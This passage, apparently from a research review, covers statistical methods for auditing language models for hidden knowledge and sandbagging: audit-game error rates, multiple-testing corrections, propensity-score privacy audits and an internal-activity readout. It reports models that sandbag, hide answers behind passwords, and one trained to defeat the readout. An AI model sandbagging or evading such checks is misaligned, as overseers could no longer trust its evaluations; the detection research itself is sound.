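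Taylor and colleagues included benign models in an audit game that the UK AI Security Institute ran in 2025. A team of auditors received five models and had to say which were sandbagging. In phase one, the team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In phase two, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train them. The organisers did not reveal the phase-one results before phase two.

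| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbaggers flagged | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Benign models flagged | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Models classified correctly | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The auditors caught a different sandbagger in each phase. In phase two, they gave both the other sandbagger and the benign model they cleared a 49% chance of sandbagging, just below the rules' 50% limit for clearing a benign model. The stated probabilities are probably exaggerated as well, since the auditors could win only by giving every sandbagger at least 90%.

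The phase-one score was worse than random, as Taylor and colleagues say, but someone who flipped a coin for each of the five models would get one or none right 19% of the time. The auditors also flagged all three benign models, which is stronger evidence. If their false-positive rate on models like these were below 37%, that would happen less than 5% of the time. However, the other team chose benign models that would look suspicious, so the rate for benign models in general could be lower.

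One of the three was a copy of the trusted reference model, padded with extra layers that did nothing. The auditors knew that the reference was benign but gave its copy a 95% chance of sandbagging in both phases. They had expected the models under test to be more capable than the reference, and became suspicious when this one wasn't. Automated tools made similar mistakes. An AI agent reading the transcripts of another benign model treated its score of 49.9%, almost exactly half, as suspicious.

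Comparisons with the reference model didn't solve the problem of false positives, because different benign models improved with different prompts. Adding random noise to a model's weights was no more reliable, since it sometimes raised scores even when the password had already unlocked the model's full ability.

#### How many benign models an auditor needs

In an earlier trial game with simpler models, the auditors flagged none of the three benign ones. Three models are too few to show that the false-positive rate is low. If the rate were 63%, each benign model would have a 37% chance of going unflagged, and all three would go unflagged about 5% of the time, so the trial cannot rule out a rate that high. A rate of 50% would be consistent with both the trial and phase one of the main game, even though the auditors flagged no benign models in the trial and all of them in phase one.

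An auditor who tests n benign models without a false positive can claim with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Benign models tested, with no false alarms | Upper limit on the false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

It takes 299 tests of benign models with no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 1%, and a single false alarm would raise the number of tests needed. Taylor and colleagues had ten models across both games, only six of them benign, and they say they cannot offer statistical guarantees.

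Training 299 controls is feasible for small models. Kane and colleagues needed about two hours on one graphics processor to fine-tune each of their models with 8 billion parameters, so 299 would take about 620 hours, compared with about 540 for all the experiments in their study. But 299 versions of one base model would not be independent evidence about other base models, because they might all share a quirk of that base model that set off the audit.

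The calculation also assumes that the controls are a random sample of the benign models an auditor might meet, but no such sample exists for deployed models. Zhang and colleagues make the same objection to privacy attacks tested on models with known training data. A low false-positive rate on those models doesn't establish a low rate on a commercial one.

#### Control behaviours

Kane and colleagues use limited-parameter finetuning, which trains a random fraction of a model's adjustable weights on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should need fewer trained weights to learn to show it openly. The researchers compare the suspect model with control models, or train it on other behaviours that it is not thought to have.

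For example, an automated search by other researchers had found prompts that made a Qwen model falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the adjustable weights on each behaviour in turn. The false claims about code reached 64% of the level produced by training all the weights, while the other two behaviours stayed at zero. Training all the weights removed the difference between the behaviours, because the model could then learn any of them.

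Control behaviours take fewer resources than control models, but some behaviours are harder to learn than others. One hidden behaviour in the study was laziness, which meant completing only part of a list of tasks. All five misbehaving models struggled to learn it with few weights, including the one that already had it. If an auditor used laziness as a control, almost any other behaviour would look hidden. Kane and colleagues say they have not established the method's false-positive or false-negative rate.

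### Searching through many methods and facts

Auditors usually try more than one method. If each of 20 independent methods has a 5% false-positive rate, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm about a benign model is 64%. The chance of a false alarm also rises when an auditor tries many prompts, layers or candidate secrets and reports the most striking result.

Dingeto's readout can be applied at any of a model's layers, and picking the layer with the best score makes a false positive more likely. To correct for this, Dingeto shuffles the data to break any real connection with the correct answers, calculates the score at every layer, and keeps the highest. Repeating this many times shows how high the best layer can score by luck. The real score has to beat these highest scores, which is harder than beating the typical score of one layer. In one test, Dingeto tried to erase some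 of a model's knowledge and then applied the readout. It identified the correct answer 30% of the time, but 8.6% of the shuffles did at least as well, so the result was not significant at the 5% level.

#### Held-out confirmation

Another safeguard is to search on one part of the data and confirm the result on the rest. Dingeto had to retract a claim that had not been checked this way. After training a model to defeat the readout, Dingeto reported that a fixed version of the readout still worked, but had tested it on the same questions used to build it. On new questions, it did no better than on questions whose answers the model had never known.

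In the earlier example, a model states 40 of 200 facts by default and 120 under elicitation. If the auditor tried only one elicitation method, they could claim a concealment gap of at least 27 percentage points. If 120 was the best result from ten methods, dividing the allowance for error among the ten lowers the claim to about 23 points. Alternatively, the auditor could choose the best method using 100 of the facts and measure elicited disclosure on the other 100. If the method recovered 60 of those, the claim would again be about 23 points, a small reduction compared with the risk of reporting a lucky result.

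#### False-discovery control

An auditor who wants to identify which facts a model holds needs to consider the false-discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. This can be much higher than the false-positive rate. Suppose a model holds 20 of 1,000 candidate facts, and a test detects all 20 but also flags 5% of the rest. The auditor will report 69 facts, and 49 of them, or 71%, will be false alarms.

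The standard remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg method. For each candidate, the auditor calculates a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as strong by chance. The auditor sorts the L candidates from smallest p-value to largest and finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is no greater than q · r/L. Reporting the first r candidates keeps the false-discovery rate at or below q, provided that the p-values are independent or related in certain ways.

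*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to guesses about training records. Each record is compared with a set of records known to be absent from the training data, and its p-value is based on the share of these non-members that look at least as much like members as it does. Because every record is compared with the same set, an unusual set will distort all the p-values in the same direction, so Zhao and colleagues adjust the p-values to allow for this dependence. Their method also needs known non-members from the same distribution as the private training data. Zhang and colleagues' objection therefore applies here too, because an outsider can rarely check that the distributions match.

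Planted facts avoid both difficulties. Each fact has its own decoys from the same random draw, and its p-value is its rank divided by the number of versions. The auditor draws the versions independently, so lucky ranks are independent too.

However, 20 versions of each fact are too few to identify which facts the model holds, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. With 100 facts and a limit of 10% on false discoveries, the Benjamini–Hochberg method would report nothing unless at least 50 planted versions ranked first. With 1,000 versions of each fact, the smallest p-value would be 0.001, and one planted version ranked first would be enough. An auditor who uses 20 versions can still put a lower limit on how many facts the model holds, but to identify them should use facts with many possible versions, such as dates of birth or account numbers.

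#### Calibrating with decoys

An auditor can create false candidates and see how many pass the test, instead of calculating p-values. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) uses such decoys to look for patterns in a language model's mistakes. The paper doesn't concern hidden knowledge, but it provides measured error rates for this kind of search.

The method starts with a list of properties that a test question may have, such as requiring several steps, and compares the model's error rates on questions with and without each property. It makes decoys by shuffling a property's yes and no labels among the questions. It then sets a threshold at which the decoys suggest that no more than 10% of the reported patterns are false. A pattern that passes must also appear in a held-out set of questions, with a difference in error rates of at least ten percentage points in the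 same direction.

To measure false positives, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the model's errors 50,000 times, which removed any real pattern. The table gives the probability that each method still reported at least one pattern, before and after the held-out check.

| Set of questions | Properties tested | Benjamini–Hochberg, before and after | Decoys, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up codes in tables | 10 | 5.4%, 1.4% | 11.0%, 3.3% |
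| MuSiQue (questions needing several facts) | 7 | 6.6%, 1.6% | 9.9%, 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 (questions about documents) | 41 | 4.6%, 1.4% | 23.0%, 8.5% |

The held-out check removed most of the false patterns under both methods, but decoys did worse than Benjamini–Hochberg every time. On LongBench v2, the researchers compared 41 properties with only 100 decoys. If all 141 differences are due to luck, there is about a 29% chance that the largest belongs to one of the 41 properties rather than a decoy, and the procedure will then usually report it. With 1,000 decoys, the chance of a false pattern fell to 9.8% before the held-out check and 3.7% after it. Repantis and colleagues say their procedure does not guarantee any particular false-discovery rate.

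One result from LongBench v2 shows the danger of searching through many properties. The model's error rate was 36 percentage points lower on questions dense with named entities. If this were the only property tested, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Correcting for all 34 properties in the analysis raised the p-value to 0.28, and on the held-out questions the difference shrank to five points.

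These safeguards also made real patterns hard to find. When the researchers simulated a true difference of 15 percentage points, the decoy procedure confirmed it less than 10% of the time. For an 80% chance of confirmation, the difference had to be about 36 to 47 points, depending on the set of questions. Likewise, an auditor testing for concealment with a small sample will miss many real secrets if the test is strict enough to prevent most false alarms.

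### Preregistering the criteria

Corrections for searching work only if the auditor counts every attempt, including those that found nothing. Preregistration makes this easier to check. The auditor writes down the methods and the criteria for success before seeing the results, so nobody can adjust them afterwards.

Kane and colleagues preregistered two criteria for choosing which models to test their method on. They started with 13 model organisms from AuditBench, a public collection of models with hidden behaviours. To qualify, a model had to show its hidden behaviour in more than 50% of replies to prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than the ordinary Qwen model it came from, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Seven of the 13 models qualified.

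This is not the method's success rate, because the screening came before the method was applied. Limited-parameter finetuning then separated all seven from the ordinary model. With seven successes out of seven, the 95% lower confidence bound on the success rate is 65%, and this applies only to organisms that clearly show their behaviour when triggered. Those that failed the screening included one trained to subtly favour Russian interests and another trained to promote itself. Subtle behaviours like these may be harder to detect. All seven comparisons used the same control model, so they provide little evidence of how often the method would falsely flag a different benign model.

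The two criteria cover the choice of models but not the fraction of weights to train. The best fraction was usually 3% to 10% in experiments on the researchers' own small models, 10% to 20% on the AuditBench models, and 15% to 25% in comparisons of a larger Gemma model with other models. An auditor with an unfamiliar model would have to choose one fraction in advance or correct for trying several.

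The preregistration for a concealment audit would list the facts, the ordinary questions, the marking rule, the elicitation methods, the number of guesses, the result that counts as an alarm, and the benign models that will go through the same procedure. The people running the audit should not know which models are benign, since auditors who expect to find a secret can mistake ordinary behavior for signs of one.

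## Auditing knowledge that nobody planted

Most models people want to audit are already trained, and nobody chose at random which facts to include in their training. An auditor can still collect facts that a model knows and facts that it doesn't, and test whether an elicitation method can distinguish them. But the two groups may differ in other ways, and the method may be responding to those differences rather than to what the model knows.

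Medical researchers have the same problem when they cannot run a randomised trial. In a trial, they assign a treatment such as a vitamin at random, so any other differences between the two groups are due to chance. In an observational study, people choose whether to take the vitamin, and those who do may be healthier because they also exercise more. Exercise is then a confounder, meaning it affects both who gets the treatment and how well they do.

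*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) applies this comparison to privacy. The treatment is putting a record in the training data, and the outcome is the attack's score for that record. Training many models, each with or without a random record, is a randomised trial. Planting many canaries in one model is a trial in which the canaries affect one another's scores, and auditing a finished model is an observational study.

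An observational study can support a causal conclusion only under two assumptions. Among records with the same measured features, membership must be as good as random (unconfoundedness), and every kind of record must have had some chance of being in either group (overlap). Assigning records at random makes both assumptions true by design, but an auditor of a finished model has to argue that they hold.

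### Random draws that already happened

Training data sometimes already contains a random draw that nobody made for the audit. In *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) use strings such as cryptographic hashes, shortened web links and cryptocurrency addresses, which are common in code and discussion forums. A known procedure generates each kind of string, so an auditor can generate as many alternatives as needed. The string from the training data is the canary, and the new ones are the decoys.

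Rossi and colleagues took 100 such strings from each of several text collections, generated 127 alternatives to each string, and tested whether open models responded differently to the real ones. The method detected every collection that had been in a model's training data and produced no false positives in seven tests on held-out text. It did produce false positives when they deliberately generated alternatives that didn't quite match the real strings, for example in capitalization.

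Few hidden facts are as random as a hash. Lottery results are nearly as random, because a machine draws them, and the auditor can list the other possible results. But a model's secrets are unlikely to be lottery numbers, and success with them would be weak evidence of how well a method finds other secrets.

### Zero-run auditing

In *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, Cebere, Even and colleagues try to audit finished models without a random draw. The auditor collects records known to be in the training data and others known not to be. For a language model, the members might be old Wikipedia pages, and the non-members might be text written after the model's release.

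Suppose the members are books published before 2020, the non-members are books published after 2023, and the model gives the same output whatever its training data. This model leaks nothing, so its epsilon is zero. An attacker can still guess which books are members from their vocabulary and subjects. If the attacker gets 90 out of 100 guesses right, the usual calculation gives an epsilon of at least 1.6.

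*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) describes simple attacks that don't use the model at all. They separated members from non-members better than existing attacks did on the datasets researchers were using to test membership inference.

#### Propensity scores

To correct for such differences, Cebere and colleagues estimate a propensity score for each record. This is the probability that the record is a member, judged only from the record itself:

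π(x) = Pr(member, given the record x)

They train a separate classifier to estimate it. The classifier must not use anything from the audited model, such as its loss on the record, or the correction would remove real leakage too. Bayes' rule then divides the evidence into two parts:

log-odds of membership = ln(π(x) / (1 − π(x))) + evidence from the model

If the model has a privacy guarantee of epsilon, with delta at zero, it gives the attacker at most epsilon of evidence. Anything the attacker achieves beyond that must come from the record.

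#### Two corrections

The global correction subtracts the most that any record could reveal by itself. If every propensity is between 0.2 and 0.8, this is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. In the book example, some books would reveal their group with at least 90% confidence, so the correction would be at least 2.2. This is more than the apparent 1.6, so the corrected bound is zero, which is correct.

The global correction treats every record as if it were the most revealing one. The pointwise correction discards correct guesses at random, easy ones more often. In the version Cebere and colleagues used in their experiments, a correct guess about a record with a propensity of 0.5 always counts. At 0.8 it counts a quarter of the time, and at 0.99 about 1% of the time. They proved that the number of correct guesses left is subject to the same limits as in an audit with coin flips.

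#### Results on images and text

Cebere and colleagues measured leakage as μ (mu), the distance in standard deviations between two bell curves, one for outputs with a record and one for outputs without it. With a μ of 1, the best attacker is right 69% of the time, as in the earlier example. With a μ of 0.6, the best attacker is right about 62% of the time.

They first ran a simulation in which the true μ was 0.67, and made an irrelevant feature of the records increasingly informative about membership. The uncorrected bound eventually rose above the true value. Both corrected bounds stayed valid, but the global one quickly became too weak to be useful.

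They then audited a GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia text. For non-members, they used passages generated by another GPT-2 model. Classifiers could tell real passages from generated ones with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.68. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so random guessing gives 0.5. The table gives the lower bounds on μ at three points in training, with ranges that cover six ways of estimating the propensities.

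| Passes through the training data | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.73 | 0.17 to 0.21 |
| 75 | 1.40 | 0.50 to 0.58 |
| 150 | 1.86 | 0.67 to 0.76 |

The correction lowered the bounds by 59% to 76%, although part of this drop occurs because the correction is conservative. The rise during training is more convincing than any single figure, because the passages and their confounders stayed the same while the model overfitted.

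The corrected bounds for image classifiers were between 0.43 and 0.65 with three training methods, and below 0.1 when the researchers trained only a simple final layer on top of an existing network. They had to make new synthetic photographs for this test because classifiers could identify an earlier set too easily.

No correction works if the groups hardly overlap. Cebere and colleagues tried to use Enron emails as members and emails from a spam collection as non-members, but classifiers separated the two with an AUC of about 0.98. The corrected bound fell to zero, so the audit could not show whether the model leaks.

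The stated confidence is exact only if the propensities are correct or exaggerate the differences between the groups. Cebere and colleagues had to estimate the propensities, so they repeated each estimate on 600 resampled datasets and reported a low result. This method is valid only for large samples and under conditions that nobody can fully check. Nobody can prove that a propensity model is right, although a critic can refute one by building a better model.

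### What separates known facts from unknown ones

Nobody appears to have applied the whole zero-run procedure to hidden knowledge. The parts would correspond as follows.

| Zero-run privacy audit | Hidden-knowledge audit |
|---|---|
| Records in the training data | Questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide the answer |
| Records absent from the training data | Questions that the model cannot answer, or that concern events after its training |
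| The attack's score | The elicitation method's score, such as a reading of internal activity |
| Probability of membership, judged from the record | Probability that the model knows the answer, judged from the question's fame, wording and difficulty |

Suppose a model knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions about famous subjects and 20 of 100 questions about obscure ones. If a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, detects only whether a subject is famous, it will sort 160 of the 200 questions correctly, and the usual calculation gives an epsilon of at least 1.1. The propensities are 0.8 and 0.2, so the global correction is 1.39, which removes the whole result.

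Known and unknown facts do differ in popularity. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 recalled 24% of the facts about the least popular subjects and 39% of those about the most popular. Llama 4 Scout recalled between 6% and 8% at every level of popularity, so an auditor would have to estimate propensities separately for each model. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) compares facts that a model holds consistently across related questions with facts that it holds less securely. The consistently held facts had a median popularity of about 7 on a ten-point scale. The less secure facts had a median of about 4 and were also more difficult.

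Events after the end of training have the same problem as the new books when used as unknown facts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that separated facts from before and after a training cutoff almost perfectly, but it did so partly by detecting what kind of thing a question was about. The labels were also unreliable, since 107 of the supposedly later facts were already true before the stated cutoff.

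A probe whose output correlates with truth may still not detect what the model believes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that probes trained on true and false statements may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is.

#### Which assumptions are doubtful

Unconfoundedness requires the auditor to measure everything that affects both what the model knows and how the method responds. Fame and wording are fairly easy to measure. Difficulty is less so, because what is hard for a person may be easy for a model. The auditor cannot use the audited model's own uncertainty as a measure of difficulty, since that uncertainty could reflect the hidden knowledge.

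Overlap is doubtful for the best-known facts. A capable model knows the capital of France, and there is no equally famous capital that it doesn't know. The auditor would have to leave such facts out and limit the claim to moderately obscure ones.

The labels are a more basic problem. Whether a record was in the training data doesn't depend on the model's behavior, but whether a model knows a fact usually has to be judged from its answers, so a fact it hides in every test will look unknown. Concealed facts would then end up in the comparison group, and a method that detected them would seem to be wrong.

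An auditor can avoid some of these difficulties by varying the model instead of the facts. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) repeats its audit on a "blind" model trained on entirely different data, and counts only the amount by which the first result exceeds the second. A concealment auditor could ask the same questions of a model that never learned the answers. Differences between the questions would then affect both results, although the two models might still respond differently to the same clues.

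### The Concealed Information Test

Dingeto's readout, described earlier, is modelled on the Concealed Information Test from forensic psychology. If a thief has stolen a ring, for example, the examiner asks whether the stolen item was a necklace, an earring, a watch, a brooch or a ring, and checks whether the suspect's sweating, breathing and heart rate change more when the ring is mentioned.

The test detects knowledge rather than lying. Ben-Shakhar (2012), in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, explains that no bodily reaction is specific to deception, and that honest suspects may also react strongly to a direct accusation. If the alternatives are neutral and no details have leaked, an innocent suspect's risk of being wrongly flagged depends only on the number of questions and alternatives. With six questions of five items each, an innocent person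 will react most strongly to the true item on four or more questions about 1.7% of the time.

In an early experiment by the psychologist David Lykken, the test detected 88% of people who had committed a mock crime and wrongly flagged none of those who hadn't. It missed more people in real investigations. Two studies of Israeli police cases found false-negative rates of 42% and 20%, with false-positive rates of 2% and 5%. Ben-Shakhar notes that the police tests averaged only about two questions each.

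The 1.7% figure assumes that the true item looks no different from the others to an innocent person. The thief chose the ring and the examiner chose the alternatives, so no random draw guarantees this. An innocent suspect who has just bought a watch may react to the word "watch". Examiners in Japan use the test in about 5,000 cases a year. They show suspects the items beforehand and often replace any that worry a suspect for reasons unrelated to the crime (Matsuda, Ogawa and Tsuneoka, 2019, *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field*). They also skip any question whose answer the suspect admits to knowing.

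Japanese courts have considered other explanations for a defendant's strong reaction to a detail. The defendant may have heard it during questioning, had a personal reason to react to it, or guessed it. A model can also favour an answer because the prompt contained it, because it is a common phrase, or because the other options look implausible. An auditor cannot solve this problem by asking the model which options concern it, since the model may be hiding something.

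### Reading recognition inside a model

In Dingeto's version, the wrong options of a multiple-choice question serve as the neutral alternatives, and internal activity takes the place of sweating. The method has four steps:

1. Find questions that the model answers correctly when nothing gives it a reason to hide the answer.
2. At one layer of the model, record the activity at the last token of each option as a list of numbers, x.
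3. For each question, subtract the average x of the wrong options from the x of the correct one. The average of these differences over all the questions is the recognition direction, w.
4. For a new question, give each option the score r = x · w, which measures how far its activity points in the direction w. The option with the highest score is the one that the model appears to recognise.

Comparing options within a question removes one kind of confounding. All four options belong to the same question, so the fame of its subject cannot by itself determine which option scores highest. Differences in the wording and familiarity of the options can still affect which one does.

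To find concealment without knowing the correct answers, Dingeto calculates a divergence score:

D = highest r among the options − r of the option the model gave

The score is large if the model strongly recognises one option but gives another, and small if it gives the option it recognises or recognises none. The direction for this score comes from a version of the model from before anyone trained it to conceal, so an auditor needs access to that version.

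Dingeto also tested whether the direction affects a model's answers. Adding it to the activity for a wrong option made a Gemma model choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. The model seems to use the direction when it answers, but a model that guesses from an option's wording might use the same one.

#### Concealment, unlearning and evasion

The table gives the share of questions for which the readout picked the correct option. The last column covers questions whose answers the model did not know.

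| Model | Concealed or removed answers | Unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models told to answer wrongly | 70% to 87% | 28% to 40% |
| Gemma model trained to answer wrongly without a trigger | 85% | 30% |
| Password-locked model made by other researchers | 93% | about 30% |
| Circuit-broken model made by other researchers | 90% | about 30% |
| Gemma model after unlearning | 39% | 35% |
| Gemma model trained to defeat the readout | 34% | 31% |

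Circuit-breaking is training that disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to produce dangerous material. It stopped the model from answering but left the answers readable. Unlearning, which is meant to remove knowledge, lowered recognition from 85% almost to the level for unknown questions. Dingeto found a similar drop in a Qwen model that others had released, but only a partial drop in Zephyr, where recognition was still 51% after one kind of unlearning.

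The drop may not come entirely from lost knowledge. In one run, Dingeto applied unlearning only to cybersecurity, but recognition also fell from 91% to 68% in biology and from 76% to 51% in chemistry. The procedure may have disturbed the activity that the readout depends on. Dingeto also points out that the readout cannot distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had.

The divergence score was less accurate than the readout because it has to separate concealed answers from unknown ones. For the Gemma model trained to answer wrongly, its AUC was 0.72, while a detector that used only the model's outputs scored 0.65 and one that used only the text scored 0.52. On the password-locked and circuit-broken models, the divergence score's AUC was 0.89 and 0.85, but the text-only detector scored 0.66 and 0.62. Known and unknown questions therefore differed in wording about as much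 as the real and generated passages in the GPT-2 audit. Correcting for the difference in that audit removed most of the apparent leakage.

The readout fails against a model trained to defeat it. Dingeto trained one to answer correctly with a trigger, answer wrongly without it, and keep the recognition scores of the options as close together as possible. The model chose the correct option 71% of the time with the trigger and only 11% of the time without it. The second figure is well below chance, so the model must still have been working out the answer to avoid it. Yet the readout performed hardly better than it did on unknown questions, and more powerful probes did not improve on it.

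### Replacing chance with a measured baseline

A model that guesses on four-option exam questions can beat the nominal chance rate of 25%. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It was right 39% of the time on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions that Dingeto also used, and 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options and therefore a chance rate of 10%. Another AI model wrote many of the wrong options in MMLU-Pro, which may have made them easier to spot.

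A score above 25% is therefore weak evidence that a model knows anything. Dingeto compares recognition with the score on unknown questions instead, and the effect of this choice can be expressed in epsilon. For an accuracy a on four-option questions, the earlier formula gives ln(3a/(1 − a)). If the readout would be right with probability b without any knowledge in the model, the same reasoning as for propensity scores gives

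ε ≈ ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(b / (1 − b))

When b is 25%, the two formulas agree. On the unknown questions, where recognition was 28% to 40%, the earlier formula gives an epsilon of 0.15 to 0.69 for knowledge that the model doesn't have.

The next table applies both formulas to Dingeto's results. Across the eight models, recognition was 40 to 54 percentage points higher than the score for unknown questions, which narrows the possible baselines for the lowest and highest results.

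| Result | Recognition | Baseline | Epsilon against 25% | Epsilon against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the eight models | 70% | 28% to 30% | 1.95 | 1.7 to 1.8 |
| Highest of the eight models | 87% | 33% to 40% | 3.00 | 2.3 to 2.6 |
| Gemma model trained to answer wrongly | 85% | 30% | 2.83 | 2.6 |
| Gemma model after unlearning | 39% | 35% | 0.65 | 0.2 |

The apparent epsilon of the eight models shrinks by 8% to 23%, so most of the evidence for concealed knowledge remains. The choice of baseline matters more when recognition is low. After unlearning, the 95% confidence interval for recognition was 30% to 49%, and the interval for unknown questions was 28% to 41%. This result is consistent with the model retaining none of the knowledge, but an auditor who used 25% as the baseline would conclude that it had retained some.

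These figures are estimates and no longer have the guarantee that a random draw provides. They use observed accuracies instead of confidence limits. Even with limits, the baseline would come from the unknown questions, but the auditor needs to know how often the readout would be right about the known questions if the model didn't know them. Known questions may have options that are easier to tell apart, which would make the baseline too low and the estimate of epsilon too high. Dingeto's strict test for known questions also leaves some partly known ones among the "unknown", which could make the baseline too high and the estimate too low.

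Other reasonable baselines give lower results. Using Chandak and colleagues' 39% for MMLU would lower the estimate from 2.6 to 2.2 for the Gemma model trained to answer wrongly. Dingeto's text-only method scored 30% on that test, but a stronger one might find more clues. The unlearned model provides a baseline on the same questions, much like a blind model. Its recognition was 85% before unlearning and 39% after. These figures also give an estimate of about 2.2, if unlearning removed the knowledge without damaging the readout.

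## What an improvement ratio shows and what it does not

Researchers often summarise an elicitation experiment with an improvement ratio, which is the model's success rate with elicitation divided by its success rate without it. If a model's answers include 20% of a set of facts by default and 60% after elicitation, the ratio is 3. A high ratio can be a sign of concealment, but it can also come from the choice of questions, the way the auditor counts answers, or an elicitation method that also raises the success rate of models that conceal nothing.

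Casademunt and colleagues' study of censored Chinese models is a useful test case because nobody trained the models for an experiment on concealment, and the published results are detailed enough to compare several measures.

### The study of censored models

Casademunt and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 topics that Chinese models tend to censor, such as Falun Gong and Tibet. Qwen3-32B answered each of the 960 questions five times. Another model scored the replies for accuracy, with 0 for misinformation, 50 for a refusal and 100 for a correct answer. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, limiting how many could come from each topic. They used 10 to tune their elicitation methods and the other 90 for the test. Because a falsehood scores lower than a refusal, this procedure favours questions that the model answers falsely.

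The facts came from answers by GPT-4.1-mini, which does not censor these topics. GPT-5.2 split those answers into single claims. Gemini 3 Flash checked the claims and later graded the Qwen models' replies against them.

The table gives the share of facts that two Qwen models disclosed under the "interrogation" score, which pools ten replies to each question.

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
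| Ordinary questions | 68.8% | 26.5% |
| An instruction to be honest or neutral | 76.1% | 26.9% |
| Writing the opening words of the model's reply | 77.4% | 36.7% |
| Having the model complete a user's message | 53.6% | 18.4% |
| Steering internal activity towards truthfulness | 84.9% | 39.5% |
| Removing the internal direction linked to refusals | 85.7% | 42.5% |
| Putting 16 truthful answers to other questions in the prompt | 85.9% | 49.7% |
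| Having the model continue a document about a censored AI and an unbiased one | 85.1% | 60.9% |
| Fine-tuning on honesty | 77.3% | 73.2% |

Having the model complete a user's message was the best method in the secret-elicitation study by Cywiński and colleagues, but here it did worse than ordinary questions. The smaller model's completions were very short, and the larger model usually went on to write another censored answer.

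The largest gain in the table came from fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B. The training conversations ended with a user asking whether the previous reply was fully honest and unbiased, and the model learned to answer truthfully. None of them concerned the censored topics, so Casademunt and colleagues conclude that the additional facts came from the model's own knowledge. The fine-tuned model still contradicted at least one fact in 37% of its individual replies, compared with 45% before fine-tuning.

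The researchers also tried two of the prompting methods on three much larger models. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest gain in the study, from 26.1% to 92.0%, when the prompt included 16 truthful answers.

### One result as four numbers

Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-VL-8B's disclosure from 26.5% to 73.2%. An auditor could report this result in at least four ways.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
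| Ratio | 73.2 / 26.5 | 2.8 |
| Difference | 73.2 − 26.5 | 47 percentage points |
| Odds ratio | (73.2 / 26.8) / (26.5 / 73.5) | 7.6 |
| Share of elicited facts missing by default | (73.2 − 26.5) / 73.2 | 64% |

The ratio means that the fine-tuned model states 2.8 times as many facts. The difference means that it states 47 more of every 100 facts on the list. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. The odds that the model states a fact rose 7.6-fold, from 0.36 to 2.73, but this does not mean that it states 7.6 times as many facts. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* warns that odds ratios always look more extreme than ratios of probabilities.

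The 64% is a minimum. If the fine-tuned model omits some facts that the original stated, more than 64% of its facts must be new.

A ratio also has a ceiling of 1 divided by the default rate, because no model can state more than 100% of the facts. *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* makes this point about medical studies. At a default rate of 26.5%, the ceiling is 3.8. A model that went from 1% to 3% would state only two more facts in every hundred, but its ratio would be 3, higher than Qwen3-VL-8B's 2.8. *What's the Risk* gives a medical example in which a risk that rises from 0.1% to 0.2% has the same ratio as one that rises from 45% to 90%.

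The ratio depends on whether the auditor counts stated or unstated facts. For DeepSeek-R1, the share of stated facts rose by a factor of 3.5, while the share of unstated facts fell by a factor of 9.2, from 73.9% to 8.0%. The odds ratio, which is the product of these two factors, is about 33 whichever outcome the auditor counts.

These measures can put models in different orders. The next table uses the best result for each model.

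| Model | Default | Elicited | Ratio | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.1% | 92.0% | 3.5 | 66 points | 33 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.5% | 73.2% | 2.8 | 47 points | 7.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | 91.7% | 2.2 | 50 points | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% | 80.5% | 2.0 | 41 points | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.8% | 85.9% | 1.2 | 17 points | 2.8 |

Qwen3-VL-8B ranks above MiniMax-M2.5 by ratio and below it by the other two measures. Neither ranking reliably shows which model conceals more. The researchers fine-tuned only the two smaller Qwen models, and nobody knows how many of the facts each model holds.

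For a concealment audit, the difference is the most useful of these measures, because the concealment gap is also a difference between two shares of the same list of facts. A reader who has both underlying rates can calculate the other measures.

### Guessing or default answers as the denominator

The usual improvement ratio compares elicited answers with the model's default answers. An auditor can instead compare the elicited answers with those of someone who guesses without the model. This second ratio measures how much information leaks through elicitation, and only it leads to a bound on epsilon.

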